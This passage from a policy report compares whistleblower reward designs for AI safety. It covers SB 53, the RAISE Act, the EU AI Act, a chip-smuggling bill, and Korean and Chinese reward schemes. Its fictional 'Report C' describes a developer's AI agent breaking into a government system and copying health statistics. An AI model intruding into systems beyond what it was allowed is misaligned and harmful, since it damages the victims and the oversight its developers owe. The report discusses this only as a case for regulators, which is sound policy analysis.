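### A listed finding

The remaining option is to publish a list of findings that can earn a reward. Engstrom proposes something similar, in which legislators or agencies mark some legal rules as eligible for rewards and leave out the vaguer ones. His lists contain only legal rules, but a safety scheme could also list findings that don't involve a broken rule.

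Gitau and colleagues, who want better protection for outside evaluators, describe several things an evaluator might see during a test. A developer might report only its favourable results, or design a test so that it predictably understated what a model could do. It might mislead a regulator about the outcome, or release a system after its tests had flagged substantial risks. Each of these could go on a list of what qualifies for a reward with little change. To cover Reports B and C, the agency could add a developer's failure to report a dangerous capability by a deadline, and its failure to tell a victim about an unauthorised intrusion.

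The agency makes the hard judgments when it writes the list, and afterwards only has to check whether a report matches an entry. An employee can do much the same check on their own. This makes a list the most predictable definition for dangers that the law doesn't cover.

A list misses whatever its writers failed to imagine, which is a serious weakness in a field that changes this quickly. Engstrom warns that precise rules can also show companies how to stay just outside them. A developer could stop running a listed test, or describe a failure as "inconclusive". For this reason, the list should include a failed evaluation only when there is something more, such as a release despite the failure or a false account of it. Tests exist to find failures, and a company that feared a paid report after every bad result would have a reason to test less.

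### What AI laws require and protect

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own policy can also be breaking state law. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must report certain critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

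The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. An earlier draft set the figure at 100 people. LawAI objected that if a model gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives and the developer lied about its test results, the draft wouldn't protect anyone who reported it. The lower figure doesn't solve this, because conventional explosives still aren't on the list.

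SB 53 protects reports of a violation of the act and of a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, but it protects fewer people than its supporters had hoped. The draft that LawAI reviewed included contractors and unpaid advisers. Late amendments narrowed eligibility to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which, according to LawAI, protects reports of law-breaking but not of lawful dangers. Her protection would be stronger if the evidence showed a breach of SB 53 itself.

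New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects reports of violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, has run an online channel for confidential reports since November 2025. Someone who reports a breach of the Act can also rely on the EU whistleblower directive.

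The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would impose no disclosure duties at all. It would protect reports on three subjects:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI.

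Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. If the words stay, the employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. They say no comparable statute requires this. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so the company could point to any token measure as a defence. In Report B, a developer that hid the capability but kept the model behind strong safeguards might have a good defence. The problem would be at least as bad in a reward scheme that copied this wording, because the employee may never learn how managers responded.

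They also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. States have passed most of the AI safety rules in the United States. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53, for example, would have no federal protection unless the report also fell under one of the bill's other two subjects.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025, and it was still pending in early November 2026.

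None of these four measures pays a reward. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act allow fines against developers but give no share of the money to the person who made the report. The Senate bill offers only remedies for retaliation, namely reinstatement, double back pay with interest and compensatory damages. A reward would need a new law or a separate fund.

### The three reports under each definition

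The table applies the definitions and the laws to the three fictional reports. The answers for the laws are judgments about facts that no court has considered. The answers for the list assume that it contains the entries suggested above.

| Definition or law | Report A: release after a failed evaluation | Report B: undisclosed capability | Report C: undisclosed intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of general law | Only if the developer misled investors or customers | Probably not | Probably, under computer crime law |
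| Breach of published policy | Yes, if the policy ruled out release | Only if the policy promised disclosure | Only if the policy promised to tell victims |
| Substantial and specific danger | Depends on what the model might do | Strong if safeguards are weak | Weak, unless it could happen again |
| Listed finding | Yes | Yes, after the deadline | Yes, after the deadline |
| SB 53 | Breach if the published framework ruled out release | Probable breach if the state's risk summaries omit it | Probably no duty to report |
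| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as under SB 53 | Much as under SB 53 | Probably no duty to report |
| EU AI Act | Possible breach if the model is on the EU market | Possible breach if the model is on the EU market | Probably not a "serious incident" |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Protected if the danger and poor response seem real | Same, but harder if safeguards hold | Protected as a suspected federal crime |

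A disclosure duty makes the most difference to Report B. Without one, the employee has a document showing that a model crossed the developer's cyber threshold, but must still persuade an official that this is dangerous enough to matter. The developer can answer that it set the threshold itself and broke no rule.

Suppose the developer had to include that result in a summary for the state and left it out. The same document shows that the developer knew about the result, and when. The official can compare it with the summary and see the omission, which is itself an offence. Nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is, because the legislature has already decided that such results are worth reporting.

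Report C shows the limits of this approach. California's critical safety incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and an agent that copies health statistics causes none of these. Yet a regulator would surely want to know that a developer's agent had broken into a government system, since the next system might control something more important. A reporting duty with a lower threshold would cover such near misses, but it would also bring in many more reports about minor ones.

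A reward scheme that relied on state duties could also be left with no violation to report if Congress overrode them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. A federal offence might therefore replace the state one, but a reward law that named only SB 53 would need amending to cover it.

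### Paying for breaches or for dangers

People who would pay only for breaches have a good argument about fairness. It is easier for a company to follow a written rule than to avoid a danger that an official will define after the event. If an employee can earn a large sum by persuading an agency that a lawful product is too risky, the company may keep its safety staff away from sensitive work. Clear rules also mean fewer weak reports. Engstrom points out that an agency with a fixed budget may investigate each tip less carefully when it receives too many, so extra reports could in theory leave offenders with less to fear.

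Trade secret law provides a further argument for rewarding only reports of suspected lawbreaking. LawAI explains that federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who gave an agency secret test results about a danger that broke no law might not be protected. A scheme that paid for such reports without changing this rule would offer her money for something her employer could sue her over.

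The argument for rewarding reports of danger is that a scheme limited to breaches would exclude many of the most important reports. A company can comply with every disclosure duty and still release a dangerous model. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter complained about the same gap in whistleblower protection. SB 53 has narrowed that gap in California, but only for a few kinds of very large harm.

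A legislature could combine definitions. It could promise rewards for breaches and listed findings, where employees most need to know in advance that they will qualify, and let an agency make discretionary payments for other substantial and specific dangers. An employee who reported an unlisted danger still couldn't be sure of a reward, but the agency could add that kind of danger to the list once the first such report had proved useful.

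## Pay a share of the penalty for a safety or security offence

If a legislature makes a dangerous act an offence, a regulator can fine the offender before anyone is hurt and pay the whistleblower out of the fine. Financial regulators already do this. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, reports that three whistleblowers shared $83 million from the SEC after Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement for using customers' money in its own trading. The danger was that Merrill might fail without enough cash to cover its customers' claims, but this never happened.

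The same method can work outside finance if creating the risk is itself an offence and the fine is large enough for a share of it to matter to an employee. American laws on cars, ships and computer chips provide examples of such offences.

### Cars and ships

The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act, which Congress passed in 2015, uses the SEC's range of 10 to 30 percent and its $1 million threshold. Employees and contractors of car makers, parts suppliers and dealerships can claim a reward for telling the Department of Transportation about a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a failure to report one. The problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, but it need not have caused a crash.

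Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, received the first award. In 2016 he told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's car safety agency, that Hyundai was mishandling engine defects. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled with the agency in 2020 over late recalls and inaccurate reports about the engines. The agency paid Kim in 2021, although it didn't finish writing the scheme's detailed rules until December 2024.

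The agency could act because car makers have a legal duty to report safety defects promptly. It did not have to work out how many engines would have caught fire if Kim had kept quiet. A disclosure duty for AI developers would likewise let a regulator act on Report B, the undisclosed capability, without estimating the harm it might have caused.

The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a judge give part of the fine to a person whose information led to a conviction. American courts may have no jurisdiction over a foreign ship that dumps oily waste in the open ocean. But ships have to keep a record of how they dispose of this waste, and if the ship then enters an American port with a false record, prosecutors can charge the company over it. In one case, a newly hired engineer on a Princess Cruises ship reported a pipe that the crew was using to bypass the pollution controls, and the company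 pleaded guilty in 2016 without anyone having to put a price on the damage to the sea.

This approach could help with Report C, the undisclosed intrusion, when the victim is abroad. If American law required developers to keep an accurate log of such incidents, a regulator could fine the developer for a false log, and the employee could claim a share of the fine without waiting for a foreign prosecution.

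### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

A U.S. Senate bill would apply penalty shares to the smuggling of AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, particularly to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. Smuggling is a security offence, but probably nobody loses money, since the manufacturer has sold its chips and the buyer has received them. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, sponsored by Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, would let the Commerce Secretary pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information. People who aren't American citizens could also claim, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad.

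BIS could use the help. When Grunewald wrote, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Rounds's office has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Insiders may also have the evidence that BIS finds hardest to get, such as an internal email that might prove a company knew what was happening. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties unless it can show that the company knew.

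Existing reward schemes mostly do not cover these offences. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) explains that the Treasury's FinCEN scheme covers breaches of sanctions but does not clearly cover violations of the 2018 law that is now the basis for export controls. The law firm that published the article represents whistleblowers and would gain from a new scheme, but its account of the gap is plausible.

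#### How much it would pay

Under the Senate's version of the payment rule, the Secretary "may" pay an award, and there is no minimum fine. Under the House text from the Office of Rep. Kean, the Secretary "shall" pay, but only if the fine is greater than $1 million. If a report led to a fine of $800,000, the whistleblower could receive $80,000 to $240,000 or nothing under the Senate's version, and would receive nothing under the House's. If the fine was $2 million and the company paid it, the House text would guarantee at least $200,000, while the Senate's would still leave the decision to the Secretary.

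The rewards could be very large because BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction. For a $100 million shipment, the maximum penalty is $200 million and the reward would be $20 million to $60 million. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, reportedly made enough components for more than a million of Huawei's AI processors and could face a penalty of over $1 billion. Grunewald estimates that an insider who had reported this when only half the chips had been made could have received more than $150 million.

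Those examples use maximum penalties in enormous cases. Grunewald also found that BIS's combined criminal and civil penalties since 1996 had a median of $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation. In such a year, whistleblowers would have shared at most $3.9 million, even if they had prompted every case and the offenders had paid in full.

In export control, the law can base the fine on the price of the chips. A bigger shipment gives the buyer more computing power, so the fine rises roughly with the danger. AI safety lacks this advantage, because a failed safety test has no price on which to base a fine.

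To set the reward within the 10 to 30 percent range, the Secretary would consider whether the information was accurate, relevant, timely and useful. The seriousness of the danger isn't one of these factors, so it would affect the reward mainly through the size of the fine.

#### How BIS would review a report

Whistleblowers could use a secure website or report anonymously, including through a lawyer, although the Secretary could require their names before paying them. They would have to submit information under penalty of perjury. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It could bar anyone who repeatedly sent in reports that weren't credible.

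The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), would have given BIS 180 days to finish most investigations and required it to update the whistleblower every 30 days. The version that passed requires BIS only to finish within "a reasonable amount of time" and provide an update every 90 days. BIS need not disclose in those updates whether an investigation exists. The looser deadlines are easier for a small agency to meet, but they make the bill less attractive to whistleblowers. Grunewald warns that few insiders will risk their careers if they may have to wait a decade for the money.

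The bill would generally exclude people who learned of an offence through compliance or internal audit work. It makes exceptions if they reasonably believed that a report was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm", if the company was obstructing an investigation, or if they had reported internally at least 120 days earlier. The financial harm test is odd for a national security law. In June 2026 Representative Julie Johnson proposed a parallel scheme for arms exports in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), which refers instead to significant harm to national security. An AI scheme would need similar wording, extended to cover death and injury. Otherwise, a safety auditor who feared a cyberattack might have to show that it would cause significant financial harm.

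#### Where the money would come from

The Senate bill would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund to pay rewards and cover the cost of reviewing reports. Once all outstanding rewards had been paid, the fund could also pay for other enforcement work. At the end of each year, BIS would keep enough to cover the rewards it estimated it still owed and return the rest to the Treasury.

Grunewald notes that a programme funded by fines may be hard to start before it has generated any, but he thinks BIS's existing penalties would be enough to get it going. But under the Senate's text, the fund would receive fines only from cases that a whistleblower started or that depended on a whistleblower's information. So BIS would have to set up the website and review the first reports out of its ordinary budget, which was $191 million when Grunewald wrote. This is probably manageable, but it's a real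 cost for an agency already short of staff.

Collecting the fines may be harder. Many smugglers work through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no American assets and too little money to pay a large penalty. Johnson's proposal would reduce this risk for the whistleblower by basing the reward on the penalty imposed rather than the penalty collected, although the fund would still need a source of money. Leading AI developers are mostly large companies with plenty of assets, so collecting fines from them should be easier.

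#### What happened to the bill

A House committee amended the House version of the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent on 20 May, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate's bill was still pending in the House in June.

By November, lawmakers were trying to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three measures already in the Senate's version, and Lau and colleagues mention a fourth that supporters were promoting at the end of the month. The whistleblower bill is not among them. Negotiators could still have added it, but it doesn't seem to have been a priority. If the whistleblower bill hasn't become law when a new Congress begins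 on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

One of the November cases also shows that a penalty share pays whistleblowers nothing when the government acts without imposing a fine. Commerce officials had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of chip smuggling, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. That might have been the most useful thing the government could do, but it brought in no fine, so an employee whose report had led to the decision would have received no reward under the bill. The same would be true if an AI regulator ordered a developer to withdraw a dangerous model but didn't fine the developer.

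### What the same formula would pay under AI laws

A legislature could add a similar reward to an AI safety law. The table applies the 10 to 30 percent range to fines of different sizes, assuming the developer pays in full. The last column also applies the House's rule that a fine must be greater than $1 million, or the same figure in euros.

| Fine for the offence | 10 percent | 30 percent | Reward if the fine must exceed 1 million |
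|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | Nothing |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million | €1.5 million to €4.5 million |
| €300 million | €30 million | €90 million | €30 million to €90 million |

Under a rule like the House's, an employee who reported a breach of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would get nothing if the fine was $1 million or less. Even without that threshold, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million for a 30 percent share to match the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, or $20 million for a 10 percent share.

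A higher percentage wouldn't help much. California's AB 2021 proposed rewards of 15 to 33 percent of fines for privacy offences. On a $1 million fine, the reward would be $150,000 to $330,000, and the maximum is only $30,000 more than under the chips bill.

The reward could be larger if there were several violations. If a developer omitted the dangerous result in Report B from four successive summaries and was fined $1 million for each omission, the fines would total $4 million and the maximum reward would be $1.2 million. But the employee would then have a reason to wait for more omissions before reporting the first. The regulator could pay a smaller percentage to an employee who delayed, although it might struggle to prove when the employee found out.

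The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and a 30 percent share would be €90 million. A European scheme like the American one could pay enough to interest a senior researcher.

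However, turnover measures a company's size and has little to do with the danger. If employees at two developers each reported that their employer had hidden the same test result, the one at the €10 billion company could receive 20 times as much as the one at a start-up, even if the start-up's model was easier to steal. These figures are also maximums, and a regulator might fine a developer that cooperated much less.

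### Three ways to repair the formula

The simplest fix is to lower or remove the threshold, as the Senate did in its chips bill. This would help employees whose reports lead to modest fines, and it is essential under a law with low maximum penalties. But a $20,000 fine would produce a reward of only $2,000 to $6,000, and the agency might spend more than that deciding the claim. A threshold of perhaps $100,000 would exclude the smallest cases while still allowing rewards for reports of a serious breach of a state AI law.

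Higher penalties would increase the reward more. They would also deter developers, whether or not anybody reported them. A legislature could follow the export rules and tie the maximum fine to something it can measure, such as what the developer spent on training the model or earned from selling it. Neither measures danger well, but both would rise as developers built larger models. But a company facing a $300 million fine has much more reason to fight it in court than one facing $1 million, and the whistleblower would usually have to wait for the outcome. Legislators may also be unwilling to impose such large fines on an industry they want to attract.

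The third repair is a guaranteed minimum, which the agency would pay for any confirmed report of an offence, even if the fine was small or there was none. This would help the hypothetical Megaspeed employee. The agency would have to fund it by pooling fines from different cases, so the total collected would limit how large the minimum could be. Suppose 15 reports qualify in a year, but only five lead to a fine, each of $1 million. A minimum of $300,000 would cost $4.5 million and leave $500,000 for running the scheme. A minimum of $500,000 would cost $7.5 million, which is more than the $5 million collected.

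A minimum reward can also encourage people to stage offences. Grunewald considers this risk under an ordinary percentage scheme and finds that two people who conspired to do this would lose money. If one commits an offence and pays a $10 million fine, and the other reports it and receives $1 million to $3 million, together they lose at least $7 million. But if the fine is $200,000 and the minimum reward is $500,000, they make $300,000. The agency could refuse to pay anyone who took part in the offence, but it would have to discover the arrangement first. It could also limit the minimum to the size of the fine, but then people who report offences would receive nothing when there is no fine, which the minimum is meant to prevent.

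Even so, a minimum reward seems worth having, because it's the only one of these fixes that works when the regulator chooses a remedy other than a fine. Staging is also a less serious problem for AI than it looks. An employee cannot easily arrange for a large developer to fail a safety test and release the model anyway, and Grunewald knows of no case in which somebody made an employer break the rules to claim a reward under a successful scheme.

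### Give the whole fine to the reporter

A more radical proposal, the fine-insured bounty, would give the entire fine to the person who reported the offence. Companies would have to carry insurance against such fines, so that person would be paid even if the offender had no money. For a $1 million fine, the employee would receive $1 million instead of at most $300,000, without the legislature having to raise the penalty.

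An insurer that might have to pay a developer's fines would want to inspect its safety practices, and could charge a careless company more. Requiring foreign resellers to buy such insurance before they handle advanced chips would also address Grunewald's worry that they may be unable to pay fines. But insurers have little experience of serious AI accidents on which to base premiums. They might charge too little and do few checks, or refuse to cover smaller developers.

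A full share also removes the loss that discourages people from staging an offence. In Grunewald's example, the conspirators would pay a $10 million fine and receive $10 million back. If an insurer paid the fine, the conspirators would gain $10 million, less any increase in their premium. The insurer would have a strong reason to look for such fraud, but it might also treat honest whistleblowers as suspects and contest their claims for years.

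Unlike BIS under the chips bill, the government would have to investigate reports without keeping any of the proceeds. For the largest fines, the extra money would probably achieve very little, because an employee who wouldn't come forward for €90 million is unlikely to do so for €300 million. The full share makes more sense for fines of a few million dollars or less, where 30 percent may be too little to make up for a lost career.

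## Pay fixed sums or by a scale of severity

Someone entitled to the whole fine still gets nothing if the regulator never imposes one. A government can avoid this problem by setting rewards in advance and paying them from money other than fines. It might offer a fixed sum for each kind of report, or publish a severity scale with higher rewards for more serious matters.

South Korea and China have used versions of this approach for years, mostly for ordinary dangers such as unsafe mines, bad food and faulty gas alarms. But some rewards in both countries still depend on a fine or recovered money, and the sums for reports that bring in no money are often small.

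### South Korea's two payments

South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which handles reports of corruption and other wrongdoing, can pay whistleblowers in two ways, according to UNODC's *Republic of Korea whistle-blower reward programme*. If an insider's report brings in money for public institutions, for example through a penalty surcharge, the insider can claim a share. Korean law calls this share compensation, although it depends on what the state gains rather than what the insider has lost. If the report brings in no money but still serves the public interest, the commission can pay a separate award.

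The government raised the ceiling on that award from 200 million won to 500 million won (about $330,000) in December 2023. Before then, people could receive 500 million won for reporting corruption but not for reporting other threats to the public, according to Asia Business Daily's *Public Interest Whistleblower Rewards Increased to Up to 500 Million KRW*.

Since August 2024, the other payment to insiders who report a breach of the public interest has been up to 30 percent of what the government gains, with no upper limit, according to Mondaq's *South Korea's 75-Year-Old Tax Whistleblower Program Just Got Stronger*. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Anti-Corruption 2026* that the limit is still 3 billion won (about $2 million) for reports of corruption, which fall under a separate law.

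Korean regulators have since moved the same way. The Financial Services Commission announced rewards of up to 30 percent of recovered gains or penalties in *FSC Abolishes Caps on Whistleblower Rewards for Market Manipulation and Accounting Fraud* (2026). The antitrust regulator now offers up to 10 percent of the surcharges it imposes, according to MLex's *South Korea puts uncapped antitrust whistleblower rewards into force* (2026). These changes don't help a whistleblower whose report brings in no money. An insider whose report brings in 10 billion won could receive up to 3 billion, while an equally important report that brings in nothing could earn 500 million at most.

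The commission usually pays far less than the maximum. It paid about 650 million won to 44 people in the second quarter of 2025, an average of about 15 million won ($10,000), according to Financial News' *How much can you get for public interest reporting?* (2025). In 2020 it paid about 5 billion won for 416 cases, an average of 12 million. In two of that year's cases, described in Asia Business Daily's *Anti-Corruption Commission*, people received 5 million won each. One had reported a military contracts officer for taking money and gifts from a company, and the other had reported someone at a public training centre for using its facilities privately.

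Neither report is likely to have brought in much money, so both payments were probably public-interest awards. The totals combine awards with shares of recovered money, so they don't show what the commission typically pays when no money is recovered. But they suggest an employee should not expect anything close to 500 million won.

The Korean award also depends on a breach of law. The whistleblower act covers breaches of listed statutes, and the list grew from 180 statutes in 2011 to 471 by 2023, according to the commission's commentary, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023). A similar scheme could reward Report B, about the undisclosed capability, only if a law required the developer to disclose the capability and the legislature had listed that law. But a list is easy to extend, and South Korea has more than doubled its list without inventing a new way to calculate rewards.

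### China's prices for hazards and hidden deaths

In China, an employee can earn a reward for reporting a workplace hazard before anyone is hurt. The State Administration of Work Safety and the finance ministry set the national rules for these rewards in *安全生产领域举报奖励办法* (2018). The Beijing city government still cites those rules as a basis for its own draft rules, *北京市安全生产举报奖励实施办法* (March 2026).

The national rules define a major hazard mainly as one so serious and difficult to fix that the business must stop some or all of its work while fixing it. For a confirmed report, officials pay 15 percent of the fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan (about $430) and a maximum of 300,000 yuan (about $43,000). From the wording, the minimum appears to apply even if there is no fine. The reward reaches the maximum at a fine of 2 million yuan.

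If a business has hidden an accident or misreported the number of deaths, officials base the reward on the number of hidden deaths, not on the fine. They pay 30,000 yuan for each hidden death in an ordinary accident. The rate rises to 40,000, 50,000 and then 60,000 yuan for the three more serious official classes of accident. The maximum is again 300,000 yuan, so at the top rate the reward stops rising after five hidden deaths.

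These sums look odd if the aim is prevention. A miner who reports a dangerous roof might receive 3,000 yuan if the owner repairs it and pays no fine. If the roof falls in and the owner hides one death, the miner could receive 30,000 yuan for reporting it. Chinese officials presumably had a good reason to pay more for exposing cover-ups, which can be very hard to detect from outside. But a scheme for AI should pay at least as much for reporting a danger before an accident, partly because an employee might otherwise gain by waiting for one.

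Shanxi, a province with many coal mines, revised its terms in June 2026. The provincial emergency management department's *山西省矿山安全生产举报奖励实施细则* (2026) keeps the national rates but raises the maximum to 500,000 yuan (about $72,000). It also doubles the reward, up to that maximum, if an employee of the mine or a close relative of someone who died reports a hidden accident within seven days.

An AI scheme could use the same bonus for Report C, the undisclosed intrusion, but the seven days would have to start when the employee learned of the intrusion. In the real Medicare case, OpenAI's security team did not document the June breach until August, so a seven-day deadline counted from the breach would already have passed.

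Shanxi's officials can also refuse a report about a hazard that the mine found itself, recorded publicly and is already fixing. A similar exception would ease the worry that rewards might discourage AI developers from testing their models. If a developer recorded a failed evaluation and held back the model until it had fixed the problem, nobody could claim a reward for reporting the failure.

Chongqing, a large city in the southwest, has a simpler system. Its work safety committee published a price list for particular findings, *安全生产重点举报事项奖励标准* (2021). At a chemical business, these include:

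- 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for failing to test, assess and monitor a major source of danger;
- 5,000 yuan for hot work, such as welding, without approval;
- 3,000 yuan for a gas leak alarm that isn't working properly;
- 1,000 yuan for letting staff work without adequate safety training.

A worker can look up the reward before deciding whether to report. However, the reward for reporting a faulty alarm is 3,000 yuan whether the fault might endanger two people in a small workshop or a whole neighbourhood beside a large plant. An AI scheme with a single reward for reporting "failure to disclose a capability" would have the same weakness, because it would pay the same amount whether the undisclosed capability was writing convincing spam or breaking into a power grid.

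In Suzhou, an industrial city near Shanghai, the draft *苏州市应急管理部门安全生产举报奖励实施办法* would let officials raise the maximum reward to 500,000 yuan if a report prevented especially grave losses. Taking account of the harm avoided is closer to what an AI scheme needs, but officials would have to decide what would have happened without the report.

Chinese employers also pay staff for reporting hazards internally. Huanqiu's *应急管理部公布12个生产经营单位事故隐患内部报告奖励案例* describes several cases from 2025 that the emergency management ministry chose as examples. A food company gave 2,000 yuan to an employee who found a wild cat stuck on a transformer, where it might have caused a short circuit or a fire. A petrochemical company paid 5,000 yuan for a report of a dripping propane pipe.

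The government encourages these payments, and staff reported more than 12 million hazards inside companies in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数* (2026). Small sums may work well when the employer wants to hear about the problem, but these payments are weaker evidence of how AI employees would respond if they expected their employer to be angry.

### Cases that end without a fine

China's market regulators, who police food, medicines, dangerous equipment and product quality, have a separate national reward scheme. They will pay for a report that leads to a closure order, the loss of a licence or a criminal prosecution, even if the offender isn't fined. Under similar rules, a whistleblower could be paid in a case like Megaspeed's, where the American government restricted the company but didn't fine it.

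The terms have been in force since December 2021, and the township of Shijie republished them in *市场监管领域重大违法行为举报奖励暂行办法* (2022). Officials assign each report to one of three levels.

| Level | What the report must contain | Share of any fine | Minimum, with or without a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detailed facts and direct evidence of an especially serious offence or suspected crime | 5 percent | 5,000 yuan ($720) |
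| 2 | Facts and direct evidence that fully match the offence | 3 percent | 3,000 yuan ($430) |
| 3 | Basic facts and related evidence that broadly match the offence | 1 percent | 1,000 yuan ($140) |

The overall maximum is 1 million yuan (about $143,000) per case. For a case without a fine, officials could pay much more than the minimum, but they don't have to. The Yunyang county government in Chongqing published terms that turn the three minimums into fixed sums. This makes the reward predictable, but also caps it at 5,000 yuan if there is no fine.

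Shanghai's market regulator pays insiders double under *上海市市场监管领域重大违法行为举报奖励实施办法* (2025). A July 2026 draft from the Beijing municipal government would let officials add 10 percent for insiders. On a reward of 5,000 yuan, that is about $70, which is probably too little to persuade anyone to report.

These levels depend more on the quality of the evidence than on the seriousness of the offence. An employee with a complete file on a moderately serious offence could reach Level 2, while one with indirect evidence of a much worse danger would be at Level 3. Rewarding good evidence may suit a regulator that receives thousands of tips about food shops. For AI, it would be better to require enough evidence to confirm a report and then set the reward by how serious the danger is.

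China also rewards tips about threats to national security, on a four-tier scale that runs from less than 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). According to Sixth Tone's *China Offers Rewards Over $15,000 for National Security Tipoffs* (2022), the largest sums are for people who "make exceedingly significant contributions". This wording lets officials reward an unusual report generously, but someone with a secret document would have little idea which tier it belonged in.

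The United States offers similar rewards for information about threats to national security. One federal statute rewards original information about illicit nuclear material and atomic weapons, and the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme pays for information that helps to prevent terrorism. As with AI, the most valuable report may be one that prevents any harm from occurring. Officials can seize and examine a smuggled weapon, but they may have to judge an AI danger from test results and arguments about what a model might do.

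### How well an employee can predict the sum

The table compares the Korean and Chinese schemes from the point of view of someone deciding whether to report. It includes only rewards that officials can pay without a recovery or a fine.

| Scheme | What decides the sum | Maximum | How predictable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, public-interest award | The commission's judgment of the benefit | 500 million won ($330,000) | Poor |
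| China, workplace hazard | A percentage of any fine, or the minimum | 300,000 yuan ($43,000) | Only the minimum is clear |
| China, hidden accident | Class of accident and number of hidden deaths | 300,000 yuan ($43,000) | Good, if the reporter knows the deaths |
| Chongqing hazard list | Type of finding | The listed price | Very good |
| China, market offence without a fine | Evidence and gravity | 1 million yuan ($143,000) | Only the minimum is clear |
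| China, national security | Officials' view of the contribution | More than 100,000 yuan ($15,000) | Poor |

The most predictable schemes pay according to simple facts, such as which alarm was broken or how many people died. These facts make it hard to separate a minor danger from a grave one of the same type. Officials with more discretion can separate them, but employees then have to guess how the officials will judge a case.

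A right to challenge the amount can reduce the uncertainty a little. Under the Chinese market rules, a whistleblower has 10 working days to ask for a review of the sum. But the request goes to the office that set the sum, so an AI scheme would do better to send such requests to someone else.

Knowing about past payments would also help employees to predict a reward. The Korean commission announces totals and describes some cases. China's national safety rules require officials to report each sum to the authority above them, but forbid them to reveal a reward without the whistleblower's consent. This secrecy protects whistleblowers, and the risk of identifying one would be high in AI, where a large reward might point to one small team. An AI scheme could publish the number of rewards at each level, combining several years if there were very few.

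Shanxi requires mines to post signs at their entrances listing what earns a reward, how much it pays and how to collect it. A legislature could require AI developers to give their staff the same information in writing. This would cost almost nothing and might bring in more reports than a modest increase in the rewards.

### Where the money comes from

Without a fine to share, the scheme needs another source of money, and whoever controls that source may be able to influence which reports earn a reward.

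#### Government budget

The Chinese workplace and market schemes use the ordinary budget of whichever level of government handles the report. The American Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program similarly relies on money that the Treasury has committed in advance. An agency funded this way can pay promptly, without having to win a case first. However, politicians can cut the budget after an embarrassing report, or never approve enough.

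Local budgets can create a more direct conflict of interest. When someone reports an ordinary hidden accident at a mine in Shanxi, the county government usually organises the investigation and pays the reward from its own budget. County officials who had failed to inspect the mine properly would have a reason to find the report wrong. Higher authorities can take over the investigation, which reduces this risk.

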